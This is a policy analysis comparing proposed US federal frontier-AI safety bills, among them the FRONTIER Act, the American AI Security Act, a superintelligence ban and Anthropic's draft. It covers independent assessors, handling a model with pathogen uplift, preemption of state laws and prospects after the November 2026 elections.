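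A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $10 billion, so a model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits would arguably pass despite the 1% chance of catastrophe. The new under secretary could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing.

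The developer would choose and pay its own assessor, as companies do with financial auditors. The assessor would lose its licence if it stopped being independent, or if it approved models that turned out to be inadequately protected and had not warned of the fault. But nobody could sue it over a catastrophe unless it had committed wilful misconduct.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that doing without such assessors would be riskier than relying on them. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen objected that rules without federal staff to enforce them are "just words on paper". *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly complains that the bill creates the position of under secretary in one line of its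 definitions, even though the under secretary would write the rules and license the assessors. The bill sets no budget or staffing for the office, apart from fees to cover the cost of registering companies.

The other bills rely less on outside firms. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. Sanders and Casar would halt advanced AI development until their new department had staff and rules. During the pause, nobody could train or modify a covered system, or release one not already on the market, according to The Standard. Reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

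The ban's effect would depend largely on how the department interpreted it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Some people would say current models already do. In Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Steinhauser praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but said he wanted a more measured approach.

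Anthropic's draft federal law would require developers to test their models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and secure their systems. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

### A model that can help make a pathogen

Suppose one of the largest AI developers discovers, a month before a planned release, that its new model gives beginners serious help in growing a dangerous virus.

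| | Who learns of it | Who decides | How fast | What appeal exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The assessor, who must alert the commerce secretary if the risk is imminent | The commerce secretary | Referral within 72 hours of the assessor's finding; no deadline for an order | A hearing at Commerce, then federal court |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through its review | The NSA, in effect | 30 days, or 60 with an extension | No special appeal in public accounts; a court challenge under general law |
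| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The new department, through its monitoring | The new department | No deadline in the sponsors' summary | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Anthropic's draft | The company's independent evaluators | Federal authorities | No deadline in public accounts | None in public accounts |

The FRONTIER Act would not require the developer to report its discovery immediately, because finding a dangerous ability is not one of the incidents that must be reported within 72 hours. Those incidents are much the same as in California's law, though theft of a model's weights or a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. The developer would have to publish its risk assessments only when it releases the model, and its quarterly reports to Commerce would cover the risks from internal use.

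The government would therefore depend on the assessor to warn it of a danger. The assessor can demand unredacted records and must report within seven days if a new ability undermines its earlier approval. A developer with $3 billion in revenue would have no assessor, so Commerce might not learn of the danger until the model went on sale.

Once alerted, the commerce secretary could suspend the release if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines the term as a present or impending risk, which seems to mean that the danger must be close, even if any deaths would come later. This reading would count against a developer who argued that a model on its own servers threatens nobody yet.

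The secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step in an emergency. The first order would last at most 45 days. If the developer asked for a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed, Commerce would have until day 40 to decide, and then five days to issue a final order. A judge could consider whether the facts justified the suspension only after that, although the developer could challenge the law's constitutionality earlier. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary would need new findings to renew it.

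The bill would require the secretary to give written reasons and state what the developer must do to have the order lifted. It would also stop officials from using other laws to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had none of these protections when Commerce restricted Fable 5 in June. Even under the bill, officials might be able to use export controls by citing a different ground, as the June letter did with foreign military intelligence.

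The American AI Security Act is more likely to catch this model, because developers would have to give the NSA access before every first release or substantial change. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes full access for 30 days, extendable once for another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. But the NSA specialises in intercepted communications and computer security, so it would need to borrow biologists. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, a default similar to one Congress removed from drug law in 1962.

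The Sanders and Casar bill would stop this release most firmly. Roll Call reports that it would ban systems with the capacity to "uplift" the design of biological weapons. Read literally, the ban would cover the model even if good safeguards kept the public from using that capacity, and an AI laboratory might have to remove from the model knowledge that vaccine researchers need.

For this case, the NSA review gives better warning, but the FRONTIER Act has the better procedure for stopping a model. The Act also covers models that a company uses only internally, which the NSA might never see. The Act's sponsors could close most of the gap in warning by adding the discovery of a dangerous ability to the list of incidents that developers must report.

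### Overriding state laws

Congress can preempt state laws, which means overriding them with federal law. The FRONTIER Act's predecessor, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have imposed a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

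The FRONTIER Act would override fewer laws, but permanently. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits of how they handle those risks, or report incidents. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws as the Act's targets. States could still apply general laws and protect children. California could therefore probably continue its lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on consumer and nuisance law. State attorneys general could also choose to receive federal reports and sue companies that broke the disclosure and assessment rules.

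The bill's sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). ICLE adds that a developer cannot train a different model for each state, so the strictest state sets the rule for everyone. It cites an estimate that differing state privacy laws could cost companies over $1 trillion in a decade. But that estimate covers a huge number of ordinary businesses, while the three frontier AI laws cover only a few developers and largely duplicate one another, so replacing them would save far less.

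A more serious problem is that the FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules has no delayed start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would then have a year to publish their first federal safety framework, and Commerce would have six months to set up its system for incident reports. In the meantime, developers might have no such duties under either California or federal law. A state could argue that its existing law survives because the bill refers to "new" obligations, but the sponsors plainly intend to replace existing state laws. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping those laws in force until the federal duties begin.

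The text may also leave states more power than its sponsors expect. A state law requiring an emergency shutdown mechanism would not clearly fall within any of the three areas. States might therefore still be able to require a safeguard against a danger after losing the power to ask for a report on it, unless a court found that the safeguard conflicted with the federal system.

Anthropic's draft would override some state laws too. Yeni Safak says this contradicts the company's June statement that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Anthropic could reply that its draft would be such a law, though the company has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

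### After the November elections

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and it went to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). He hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). No hearing seems to have taken place. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, and both versions of the Sanders and Casar bill are also in committee. Nobody has introduced Anthropic's draft. All the pending bills will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

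In a separate effort on catastrophic risk, Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were revising a 2023 bill in September, and drafts reportedly made companies legally responsible for reducing harm from their models (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). The senators do not seem to have introduced the new version. Thune, who leads the Republican majority, will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January.

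*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) notes that Frank Pallone is in line to chair that committee, which has the main responsibility for the FRONTIER Act. Trahan will be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority, so a new version of the act might override fewer state laws.

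Congress is having a similar argument over whether to create a new committee for AI or rely on existing ones. The June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own committees' authority. In the Senate, Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint AI committee.

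Any bill would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In September he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. They would need four Republican senators just to get past a filibuster, the Senate's usual means of blocking a bill.
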